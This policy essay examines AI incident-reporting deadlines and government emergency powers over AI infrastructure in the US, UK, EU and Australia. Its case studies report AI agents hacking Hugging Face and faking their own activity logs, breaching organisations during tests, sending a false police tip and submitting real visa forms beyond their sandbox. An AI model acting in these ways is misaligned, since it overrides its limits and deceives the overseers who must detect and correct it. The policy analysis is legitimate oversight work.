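How quickly a government learns of an incident depends partly on when the law starts the reporting deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul first signed New York's law, she promised in a memo that companies would have to report within 72 hours of their "determination" that an incident had occurred (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A company could put off that determination for as long as it kept investigating. New York now also starts the deadline when the company learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which can be checked later against the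 company's emails. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, but it isn't clear whether that means seeing the event or concluding that it meets the legal definition.

California would also struggle to enforce its own deadline. The text of SB 53, as CounselStack reproduces it, requires the state's reporting form to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but not the date the company discovered it. If a report arrives two months after an incident, officials can't tell whether the company took that long to notice or noticed at once and delayed its report. Adding the discovery date to the form would fix this.

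### Which incidents count

Reporting deadlines matter only for incidents that must be reported. New York and Illinois use California's definition of a "critical safety incident", which requires actual harm except when a model deceives its developer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) considers whether the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits that exception and concludes that it arguably doesn't.

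The exception has three conditions, and each is open to argument. The model must have used deception to subvert the developer's controls, but perhaps the agents just used every available means to finish their task. It must have done so outside a test designed to provoke deception, which was probably true, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill. The episode must also demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which is the hardest condition to show when nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small. A company may have to finish its investigation before it knows whether it must report the episode, although the purpose of reporting is to alert the government that an investigation is needed.

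California's officials reached the same conclusion. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, outside investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the case for deception stronger than it looked when Snow spoke. The third condition is no easier to meet. Breakouts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards didn't trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

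Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A cyberattack counts even if nobody is injured, so the code comes closer than the state laws to covering what happened at Hugging Face. But the act applies to models that a company has put on the European market, and one of the models involved was unreleased. The deadlines also run from when the developer learns that its own model was involved, so the time taken to establish this doesn't count.

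The United States has no equivalent federal duty. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists general laws that might apply, such as the rule that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if the behaviour does not affect investors, consumers or personal data. Several bills in Congress would change this, but none had become law by late November (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

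In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, though no statute backs the demand. It asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a disclosure process (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with a much better definition of an incident than the states have. It covers any case in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no one outside the company is affected. The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident. The definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page.

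Under that definition, the Hugging Face attack would clearly count, and a developer could determine this in an afternoon. But the guidance is voluntary, and the word "immediately" does not make clear when the reporting period begins.

### Where the time went in 2026

The incidents of 2026 show how much sooner governments could have learned of them under a reporting deadline. The last column assumes that each developer had a duty to report within 72 hours of discovery, and that the duty covered the incident.

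| Case | Event | Developer knew | Disclosure | Time a 72-hour deadline would have saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 7 to 37 days |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | None |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Unknown |
| Anthropic, visa applications | May and August | By October | October | Unknown |
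| Anthropic, false police tip | July | Late September | Early October | Days |

In the Medicare case, detection took between 44 and 74 days and notification between 10 and 40, both of which were too long. Once OpenAI knew that its agent had opened files on a government health portal, it is hard to think of a good reason for waiting even ten days to report it. A legal duty to notify would have helped more than a contact point, because a company of OpenAI's size could surely have found someone in the Australian government to call.

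The problem at Hugging Face was attribution. Hugging Face noticed the attack quickly and disclosed it on 16 July, three days after it ended. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to the public broadcaster KQED, and Hugging Face correctly guessed that an AI agent was behind it but didn't know whose. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. A reporting deadline would not have helped, because OpenAI acted sooner than any existing deadline requires.

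A contact point could have saved several days. If Hugging Face had phoned one on 13 July, the duty officer could have asked each frontier developer whether it was running any hacking tests and whether it recognised the attacker's addresses and tools. There are few frontier developers, so ringing all of them might take a morning. This would have worked only if OpenAI could search its records quickly and was willing to answer.

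The delay at Hugging Face may also have started in May, when OpenAI acknowledges it detected irregular activity, according to Mission Local. The outside investigators examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem, so it is unclear whether the company missed the significance of what it saw in May or understood it and carried on. In either case, a duty to report near misses might have warned the government weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

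Anthropic's cases look mostly like failures of detection. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. The earliest breach was in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Members of Congress wanted to know why it had taken so long. In a letter on the website of the Office of Rep. Casar, they asked for a complete timeline, whether Anthropic had collected network logs from its tests, and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". If nobody was reviewing the logs, a reporting deadline would not have helped.

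The clearest example is the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed it in late September, and the police learned of the incident in early October. Hoefer notes that the police criticised a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the incident. Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip. The police had the message throughout, but had no way of knowing that a machine had sent it.

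The delay in the visa application case is harder to divide up, because without a date of discovery, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was slow to notice the incident or slow to report it. A model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form couldn't load the copy, so it found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete applications across May and August, none of which the State Department processed. Anthropic reported the incident to the government itself and disclosed it publicly in October.

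Companies can do much more than governments to improve detection. If a developer reviews its agents' logs every *R* days and each review catches what happened, an incident goes undetected for *R*/2 days on average and *R* days at most. With weekly reviews and a 72-hour deadline, the Australian government would have heard about the Medicare portal by 28 June. This calculation overstates how well log reviews work, because agents can hide what they did, as OpenAI's agents tried to do. The federal guidance asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs for this reason, and a reporting law would be more useful if it required them too.

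One incident can also help developers find others. Matias and Zhang (2026) observe in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's disclosure, AI companies quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. They found them because they had started looking. A government could make such searches routine. When a contact point receives a report of a new kind of failure, it could ask every other frontier developer to search its own records for the same failure and answer within a week. This would take little effort, and it might have exposed several of these cases in May or June 2026.

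Outsiders sometimes link an incident to a developer before the developer discloses it. In September, Mission Local noted a Reuters report linking OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website. SB 53 didn't cover that incident either.

### A 24-hour duty

Apollo Research published a much stricter proposal before any of these incidents. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) suggests that developers be required to notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering an incident. His definition of an incident is more original and interesting than the deadline, since it is designed to let a company decide quickly whether it has had one.

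Before releasing a frontier system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat to national security. The argument would consist of specific claims, each backed by evidence. One claim might be that the system can't help someone without cyber expertise attack the power grid. Any event that weakens a claim would count as an incident. If the developer found a criminal using the system to plan an attack on a substation, it would have to tell the government, because the discovery casts doubt on that claim. It wouldn't first have to estimate how many people the attack might have killed.

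Ortega works through an example in which a criminal uses an AI system to write convincing fake emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer had claimed that its safeguards would stop this. The developer calls the agency six hours after discovery, and the agency warns the grid company and passes the attacker's details to the police. About 20 days later, when the danger is over, the agency starts to investigate the cause, with access to the developer's records and its model. The agency can then order all relevant developers to fix the weakness.

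Other dangerous industries already have deadlines for reporting incidents. Nuclear plants in the United States must report incidents within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity, and laboratories must report within 24 hours if a genetically engineered organism escapes containment. Their rules also cover near misses. In 2024, for example, a nuclear operator reported that a backup containment structure had been out of operation for eight hours, although there was no sign that the reactor would melt down.

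These comparisons support the deadline better than they support the definition. A nuclear operator has a list of physical events, such as an emergency cooling system switching on, that either happened or didn't, but whether an event "weakens a claim" is a matter of degree. If a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times and complies once, it is unclear whether that weakens the claim that its safeguards are robust. Ortega leaves the standard of evidence for later research, but without one, two honest companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same event.

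He concedes that the scheme also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, because a company that claims less will have less to report. To counter this, he proposes that the agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims, for instance that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But almost any misuse weakens a claim that broad. By his own account, a novice who used the system to write and spread malware would count. A popular AI system may have many such users, and the agency would again have to decide which reports matter.

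The proposal's biggest limitation is that it covers only systems that a company has released to the public. This became obvious only in 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The model they used was unreleased, so it would not have needed a national security case. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write cases for internal use as well. They should, since the most capable models run inside companies first, sometimes with safeguards turned off for testing. He also leaves open how hard developers should have to look for incidents, and whether anyone must report on open-weight models. A reporting duty that starts at discovery is weakest against slow detection, which was the main cause of delay in most of the cases above.

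The gap in reporting may be harder to close for open-weight models. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that freely available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm, no developer would have logs of it and no frontier developer would have a duty to report it, so the first report would have to come from a victim. This is one reason to let anyone report incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that take reports from users and victims as well as companies.

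### Floods of reports

Short deadlines can lead to more false alarms, as critics often object, because companies have less time to investigate before reporting. If one in ten suspicious events that a developer investigates proves real, the developer might file ten reports under a 24-hour deadline but only one under a 15-day deadline.

Whether ten reports for each real incident is too many depends on how the law defines an incident. Under California's definition, that would probably mean a few dozen reports a year, which one office could easily read. Under a definition that covers every misuse of a popular chatbot, a single developer might file hundreds a day. If each report takes 20 minutes, one duty officer working around the clock can handle 72 a day. So a government worried about getting too many reports should narrow the list of events that need an urgent call, and keep the deadline short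 for those.

Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a sensible scheme in which companies must report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and may report near misses. But voluntary reporting of near misses would have left out much of what happened in 2026, when few people were hurt. It would be better to make these reports compulsory, with longer deadlines. New York will require large developers to send it a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and that summary could include a list of near misses. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports for less urgent matters, partly because they don't distract engineers who are trying to stop an incident.

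One proposal for urgent cases is that a company send a simple notice first and a full report once the problem is under control. This answers most of the objection that 24 hours is too short to understand what happened. A useful first notice needs to cover only what the company saw, when, whether it is still going on, and who else may be affected. California and Illinois both let developers amend a report later, so they can correct early mistakes.

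A company may still be reluctant to write down what went wrong. Hoefer points out that a candid report helps people prevent the next incident but is just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to prove what the company knew. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which keeps them from journalists and competitors but not from the state's own lawyers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes the problem worse. In the version that passed the Senate, developers send every report to the attorney general, who is also the only person who can sue them for penalties. An engineer who isn't sure whether an incident must be reported will ask a lawyer before reporting it, and the lawyer may well advise waiting until just before the deadline.

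It would be wiser to make the urgent call to people whose job is to help, and let a regulator have the written report a few days later. Governments could also promise not to treat a prompt first notice as an admission that the incident met the legal definition.

### Reports that nobody acts on

The more serious objection is that reporting an incident doesn't stop it. Arnold and Llerena worry that reports will go to state agencies with little authority, so that society bears the burden of reporting and gets hardly any benefit. California's law says only that officials "may" pass reports to the federal government, and it doesn't require a developer to tell the victim. Under this law, the Australian government would hear of an incident like the one at the Medicare portal only if a California official thought to contact it.

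The states' 24-hour rule for imminent danger has the same weakness, because it lets the developer choose an "appropriate" authority, which might mean the local police, the FBI or an emergency management agency. An engineer could reasonably call the police at night and reach someone who has never heard of the company. If the law named the emergency contact point instead, the developer's report would start a response.

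Other governments should copy a provision in the Illinois Senate's version of the bill, which requires each large developer to file the names and contact details of three people so that the state knows whom to ask. The provision limits their job to receiving inquiries about the act and doesn't require anyone to answer at night, but it puts into law the list of direct numbers that a contact point needs.

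Faster reporting might not have prevented much of the harm in the 2026 incidents. By the time OpenAI recognised the agents as its own on 20 July, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week. The false police tip and the visa applications did their limited damage on the day the models sent them. In cases like these, early notice mainly helps victims to check their systems and other developers to look for the same fault, which doesn't require a 24-hour deadline. The deadline is more useful when an agent is still running or a stolen model is still spreading, and the government then needs to know what it is allowed to do. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November California published recommendations for new AI safety laws that include ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

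## How to review emergency powers: the United Kingdom as a worked example

A powers review checks, before any crisis, whether existing law permits each action that an AI emergency might require. Officials who skip it will have to do the same work during the emergency, possibly while an AI agent is still running. The United Kingdom is a useful example because one statute gives ministers such wide emergency powers that a review can look unnecessary.

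### The procedure

It is best to start with a list of actions, because officials who start with a list of laws may never notice what the laws leave out. In an AI emergency, a government may need to:

- obtain information from a developer, such as what a model can do and where copies of it are running
- restrict a model, for instance by suspending public access to it
- isolate a data centre from outside networks, or close it
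- direct a cloud provider, for instance to suspend a customer's accounts
- preserve evidence, such as activity logs and stored copies of the model
- requisition computing power, for instance to restore a failed public service.

For each action, the reviewers find every law that might authorise it and put the same seven questions to each one:

1. What triggers the power?
2. Whom does it bind?
3. Does it reach AI infrastructure, such as data centres, cloud services and stored models?
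4. How fast does it work?
5. Does it reach abroad?
6. What limits it?
7. Can anybody carry out the order?

One bad answer can make a power useless for a given action, even if the other six are good. Lawyers can answer most of the questions, but the last one needs an engineer. If a minister lawfully orders a cloud provider to stop a particular model, the provider may not know which of its machines are running it. A data centre's staff may be able to disconnect the whole building but not one customer's servers. The order to preserve evidence should go out before the order to close whenever there is time for both, because switching off a machine wipes its working memory, which may hold the best evidence of what an agent was doing.

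### What the Civil Contingencies Act allows

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets ministers respond to an emergency by making temporary laws, called emergency regulations, before Parliament has approved them. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK or one of its regions, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes only death, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption of money, food, water, energy, fuel, communications, transport or health services.

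That list covers consequences, not causes, so neither AI nor floods are on it. A nationwide card payments outage would count as a disruption to the supply of money even if engineers never found out whether an AI agent caused it. Loss of control isn't enough by itself. If agents have escaped but done no damage, officials must be able to explain how the agents might cause one of the listed harms.

It is unclear whether a failure of cloud computing would count as disruption of "a system of communication". The Act lets ministers remove this doubt by adding the disruption of a particular system or service to the list, if both Houses of Parliament approve. They should do this for cloud computing now, while there is no urgency.

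Ministers must also meet three conditions in section 21 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur; new provision must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it; and the need must be urgent. If another law already allows the action, ministers can still use emergency regulations when relying on that law would risk serious delay, when it might not be effective enough, or when working out whether it applies would take too long. The last of these is especially useful for AI, since few lawyers could be sure at short notice how a telecoms statute applies to a model running on rented servers. A good powers review would make this provision less necessary by answering such questions early.

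Once the conditions are met, regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. They can ban activities, require people to perform tasks, override other laws, and allow officials to take or destroy property with or without compensation. According to the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* (2004), the Act's list of purposes includes protecting banks, communications and public services, and is not exhaustive. All six actions fit within these powers. Requisitioning computing power is the least obvious fit because a cloud service isn't clearly "property", but ministers could order the provider to run the work instead of seizing its machines.

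The regulations can bind any person or company they name, but they can't introduce conscription, ban strikes, or amend the Human Rights Act or Part 2 itself. The maximum prison sentence for breaking them is three months. Every measure must be proportionate. This would be hardest to show for a measure that closes a data centre hospitals depend on. Courts can strike down regulations that breach human rights, even those that amend an Act of Parliament.

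How fast the government can make emergency regulations depends mainly on preparation. The monarch normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would risk serious damage. The minister must sign a statement describing the emergency and declaring that the regulations are appropriate, proportionate and compatible with human rights. Lawyers might need a day or more to write workable regulations from scratch, but a few hours if they have a draft on file. Once the regulations are made, officials can act much faster, because the regulations can authorise a named person to give spoken orders.

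Some of the arrangements suit floods better than software. Regulations must provide for a coordinator in each English region they cover, and one each for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Restricting a model across the whole country would therefore require 12 coordinators, compared with one for closing a single data centre in Slough.

Parliament gets involved within days. Suppose a minister makes regulations on a Sunday in August, while both Houses are in recess, and presents them to Parliament on the Monday. The Houses must return by Thursday, and the regulations lapse unless both approve them by the end of the following Sunday. Parliament can also amend or end them at any time. Even with approval, they last no more than 30 days, although ministers can make new ones and repeat the process. Thirty days should be enough to contain escaped agents that still depend on a few known data centres,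 but it would be far too short to deal with a stolen model that criminals have copied onto their own machines. In that case, Parliament would need to use the time to pass an Act.

Under the Act, the emergency can be anywhere in the world, but ministers must specify the parts of the UK to which the regulations apply. A minister could therefore respond to an AI agent running in Virginia, but mostly by giving orders to people and companies in the UK.

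### Why ministers have never used it

No government has made regulations under Part 2, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* (2022) gives the fullest official explanation. Ministers considered the powers carefully during the pandemic but found they didn't need them. The government prefers emergency laws written for a particular sector, such as energy or water, because Parliament has already examined them and the people who must use or obey them know what they contain.

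The review recommended no change to the powers or to the safeguards on them, which officials call the "triple lock". In an earlier consultation, 77% of those who answered a question about the triple lock opposed changing it. The review did recommend abolishing the regional coordinators, because the regional government offices they were meant to work with had closed. In July 2026, the Act still required their appointment.

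Ministers managed without Part 2 during Covid, but they may need it in an AI emergency. In 2020 an existing public health law let them restrict movement and gatherings, and Parliament had time to pass the Coronavirus Act, which took about a week. Britain has no equivalent law for AI, and Parliament wouldn't have a week to pass one if an AI agent were making thousands of attempts to break into other systems in a few hours.

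The Cabinet Office also tells emergency planners not to assume that Part 2 powers will be available, because they are a last resort. This is good advice for a council preparing for floods, because the council has other powers to rely on. A national AI plan can follow it only if other powers cover AI.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The most relevant new powers are in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was not yet law at the end of November 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the Bill on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

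The Bill would update the 2018 cybersecurity rules, which cover energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some online services, such as cloud computing. According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026), it would extend them to data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for itself. The rules would also cover companies that manage other organisations' IT, and regulators could designate important suppliers as "critical" and regulate them too.

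The version the government introduced in November 2025 would let the technology secretary give directions. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) describes this as a power to instruct regulators, and the organisations they supervise, to take specific and proportionate measures against credible cyber threats to national security. For example, ministers could order an operator to monitor its systems more closely or to isolate a high-risk network.

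This power has some advantages over Part 2. The trigger is a credible threat rather than an emergency, and ministers wouldn't have to write new regulations at night. It would also bind the companies that own much of the AI infrastructure in Britain. But it doesn't obviously bind an AI developer that rents its computers, so a minister who wanted to restrict a model might have to go through the data centre or cloud provider. The trigger leaves out some AI emergencies too. An AI agent attacking the electricity grid would surely count as a cyber threat to national security, but a medical chatbot recommending dangerous doses probably wouldn't.

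The Bill's narrow scope is deliberate. Its long title, on the UK Parliament website, refers to systems used or relied on for "essential activities". In a parliamentary debate on the Bill, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the government defended the precise scope of the existing rules: "We regulate only where we must". *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reported that the House of Lords National Resilience Committee concluded in November that the Bill's scope is too limited. Both positions are reasonable. It would be excessive to make every small firm follow the security rules of a power station, but an AI model can start an emergency without being part of any essential service. A power that applies only in a crisis therefore doesn't need to cover the same companies as an everyday duty.

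On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the amendment was meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. The power would therefore probably not be usable on the day the Bill becomes law.

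The new AI clause is triggered by an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, according to *Cyber security*, Miller's opinion piece for the broadcaster LBC. He objects that a company can't lose oversight it never had, and that reporting near misses would remain voluntary. Miller runs a business that monitors AI agents, so he would gain from stricter rules, but he has found a real problem with the wording. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister replied that he might have to write to her. Duty officers will struggle to recognise such an incident if the minister can't give an example of one.

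Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world and give the government broad discretion to inspect them and test their systems. Its practical reach will depend on the secondary legislation. If she is right, it would be the only power considered here designed to reach a foreign developer directly, though it would only let the government investigate an incident, not stop it.

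### Older powers

Several older laws could help with parts of an AI emergency. Under the Communications Act 2003, ministers can direct Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, to suspend or restrict a provider's service to protect public safety or national security. This could cut a data centre's connections, but it would be a crude way to stop one model, because other customers might use the same network.

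The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is more precise. It lets a minister give a telecommunications operator in the UK a "national security notice" requiring it to take specified steps, including steps to deal with a civil emergency. An independent judicial commissioner must approve the notice. The legal definition of "telecommunications operator" is broad and may well include many cloud providers, so a powers review should establish which ones. Most AI developers fit the definition less easily.

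The police can search for and seize evidence with a warrant, but a magistrate normally needs reasonable grounds to believe that somebody has committed a serious offence. Hacking is an offence only if a person knew that the access was unauthorised. If an AI agent broke into a company's systems and no human intended it, the police might be unable to show that there was a crime, so they might not get a warrant for the logs, which could then be lost.

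### Actions against powers

The table shows which of these laws could support each action. The entries for the Bill assume that it passes in roughly its November 2026 form.

| Action | Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Older powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain information from a developer | Yes | After an AI incident, once secondary legislation exists | Police warrant, if there is a suspected crime |
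| Restrict a model | Yes, within the UK | Indirectly, through a regulated host | Crude, by cutting network access |
| Isolate or close a data centre | Yes, if proportionate | Isolation probably; closure doubtful | Crude, by cutting network access |
| Direct a cloud provider | Yes, within the UK | Yes, against a cyber threat to national security | Probably, if it counts as a telecommunications operator |
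| Preserve evidence | Yes | Probably, from regulated companies | Police warrant, if there is a suspected crime |
| Requisition computing power | Yes | No | Doubtful |

Only the Civil Contingencies Act column has a "yes" in every row. So for several of the six actions, Britain's clearest legal basis is a law that no minister has used and that the government tells planners not to count on. The legal basis is weakest for restricting a model and requisitioning computing power. Some parliamentarians have proposed amendments to create a shutdown power, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, has also made proposals.

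### Three hard cases

Suppose first that a company in Britain runs a dangerous model only for its own staff. Part 2 would apply, because emergency regulations can bind anyone in the country, whether or not the public can use the model. The Bill might not apply, because it covers a company's own data centre only if the site reaches 10 megawatts. If an AI chip and its cooling together draw 1.5 kilowatts, a site of that size holds about 6,700 chips, while a copy of even a large model can run on a few dozen, so the company could easily run the model in its own building without reaching the threshold. If it rented space in a commercial data centre, the 1-megawatt threshold would usually bring the host under the rules, but the host probably wouldn't know what the model was doing.

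The bigger difficulty with an internal model is finding out that it is dangerous. Operators covered by the Bill would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, including one that affects the security of their systems without interrupting a service. The government could therefore learn quickly that a model had escaped from a large data centre. But the requirement probably wouldn't cover a model that tried to deceive its developer and failed, so the government would have no reason to suspect that such a model existed, even though it would have ample power to deal with it.

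When the model runs abroad, the government may instead know exactly where the danger is but be unable to stop it. Ministers could order British networks to block the addresses an agent is using, British companies to disconnect it from their systems, and cloud providers to suspend its accounts on servers in the UK. These orders would protect some victims, but a capable agent could rent servers in another country and return from a new address. The effect of an order to the developer would depend on whether it had staff, customers or assets in Britain that it cared about. The quickest remedy is still for the contact point to call the developer's on-call engineer, and then the government of the country where the model is running.

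Part 2 is best suited to a credible warning that comes before any harm. Suppose a developer reports that a model skilled at hacking has copied itself to unknown servers, but nobody has yet found any damage. Under the Act, an emergency is a situation that *threatens* serious damage, and damage to human welfare includes events that "may cause" death or disruption, so a minister doesn't have to wait for a blackout. The Act also covers emergencies that are about to occur, so a minister could arguably act even earlier, when the model is about to escape.

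The minister must still be satisfied that the threat is serious and that each measure is proportionate to it, so weak evidence might justify only a duty on developers to answer questions and keep their logs. Such narrow regulations would be a sensible first use of Part 2, but they might be hard to obtain. Ministers are used to thinking of the Act as a last resort for catastrophes, and may not want to be the first to use it in response to a phone call from a software company.

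The Bill would help less with an early warning. Its direction power could apply, since the copied model would probably count as a credible cyber threat to national security. But the new AI clause applies only after an incident, so officials could use it to find out why a model escaped but not whether one is about to escape.

### What the 2027 review should settle

The government could fix these gaps through its next five-yearly review of the rules under the Civil Contingencies Act, which it must complete in 2027 and has chosen to extend to the whole Act. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a call for views, was open from 14 July to 4 October. Officials asked whether the definition of an emergency is right, whether the triple lock is still appropriate, and whether the Act should cover more operators of critical infrastructure. They also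 asked about the use of emergency powers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but didn't mention AI. The government promised a response within 12 weeks of closing, by 27 December.

One of the questions comes from the Covid-19 Inquiry, which recommended that the government consider using Part 2 as a temporary framework in the first stage of a serious emergency, until Parliament can pass a more specific law. The inquiry was considering pandemics, but its recommendation fits AI even better. Ministers could use Part 2 to contain the danger for up to 30 days, under Parliament's supervision, while lawyers drafted a law better suited to the emergency.

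Roger Hargreaves, who directs the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, told peers in July that the government was considering whether it needs powers over a business whose conduct might lead to an emergency, even if that conduct makes commercial sense (National Resilience Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). He compared such powers to environmental law, which restricts profitable activities that harm other people. He didn't mention AI in that answer, but a developer testing a dangerous model with weak safeguards would fit his description. He also said that the government was preparing a defence readiness Bill to build up supplies and infrastructure before a war. That Bill could include rules on requisitioning computing power, although a power meant for war might not be available for an accident.

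Some improvements don't need a new Act. Schedule 1 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lists the organisations that must cooperate and share information in local emergency planning. It includes phone networks, railways and the Coal Authority, but has no category for data centres, cloud providers or AI developers. Ministers can amend the list, and adding the largest data centres and cloud providers would give emergency planners a legal right to their cooperation before an emergency. The government should not add every company in these sectors, because a small AI company would have little to contribute to something like a county flood plan.

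Drafting the emergency regulations now would be the most useful step. One short draft could require developers and cloud providers to answer questions and preserve evidence, and another could restrict a model or isolate a data centre. Each would need a template for the minister's statement and a note explaining how escaped agents could cause the kinds of damage listed in the Act. Engineers at a few large providers should check that they could carry out the orders.

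The main argument against drafting regulations in advance is that ministers may use them too readily. That risk is real, but regulations written in a panic would probably be broader and worse, and nobody outside government would have seen them. A parliamentary committee could examine the drafts before an emergency, giving them some of the scrutiny and familiarity that the government values in its sector laws. The government is already rebuilding its "war books", the plans it would follow in a conflict. The security minister, Angela Eagle, told the same committee that the point of having a war book is to avoid making things up as you go along.

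## Emergency powers over AI infrastructure in the United States, the European Union and Australia

The United States has no equivalent of the broad powers in Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act. Declaring a national emergency lets the president use powers that Congress has placed in other statutes (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court*, 2026). Reviewers in Washington must therefore answer the seven questions of a powers review for each statute separately. Australia has a fast-acting power written for infrastructure emergencies, but it only partly covers AI companies. The EU has new powers over AI models, but lawmakers designed them for regulation rather than emergencies.

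### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct private industry for national defence, a term the law defines broadly. In 2003 Congress extended the definition to cover protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, including "cyber-based" systems (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2024). An attack by AI agents on hospitals or the power grid would almost certainly qualify, whether or not a foreign power was behind it.

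The Defense Production Act is most useful for obtaining computing power, because the government can make a company put a federal order ahead of its other work. If an attack wiped hospital records, officials could make a cloud provider restore them before it served any commercial customer. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an order that responds to a disaster can give the company as little as six hours to accept or reject it. The government would have to buy the service because, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953.

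It is much less clear that a president could use the Act to stop a model. The closest thing to a test came in February 2026, when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates two demands Hegseth might have made. Supplying Claude without Anthropic's contractual restrictions might count as selling an existing product on new terms, which would favour the government because the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Retraining Claude to remove its safeguards looks more like making a new product. Some federal agencies believe they can order a company to make something it doesn't normally sell, but James Baker, a former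 military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly.

An order to stop running a model does not require a company to supply anything. To defend such an order, the government's lawyers would probably rely on the Defense Production Act's allocation power, because the Commerce Department's rules say that an allocation order can make a company stop production or forbid it to use its facilities for some purpose. On that reading, officials could order a data centre to stop running a dangerous model and use its machines for defence work. The developer would reply that the Act exists to get things supplied, and that courts are wary of reading huge powers into vague wording. The allocation power has barely been used since the Korean War, so there is little precedent for either side. The developer probably has the better argument unless the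 government really needs the computers for something else.

The legal answer may not matter much in the first few days. Disobeying an order is a crime, so Rozenshtein says a company would most likely comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order, which can take days. By then, responders might have contained the escaped agents. But a threat alone may not make a company comply. Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand, and President Trump responded by telling all federal agencies to stop using the company's tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026).

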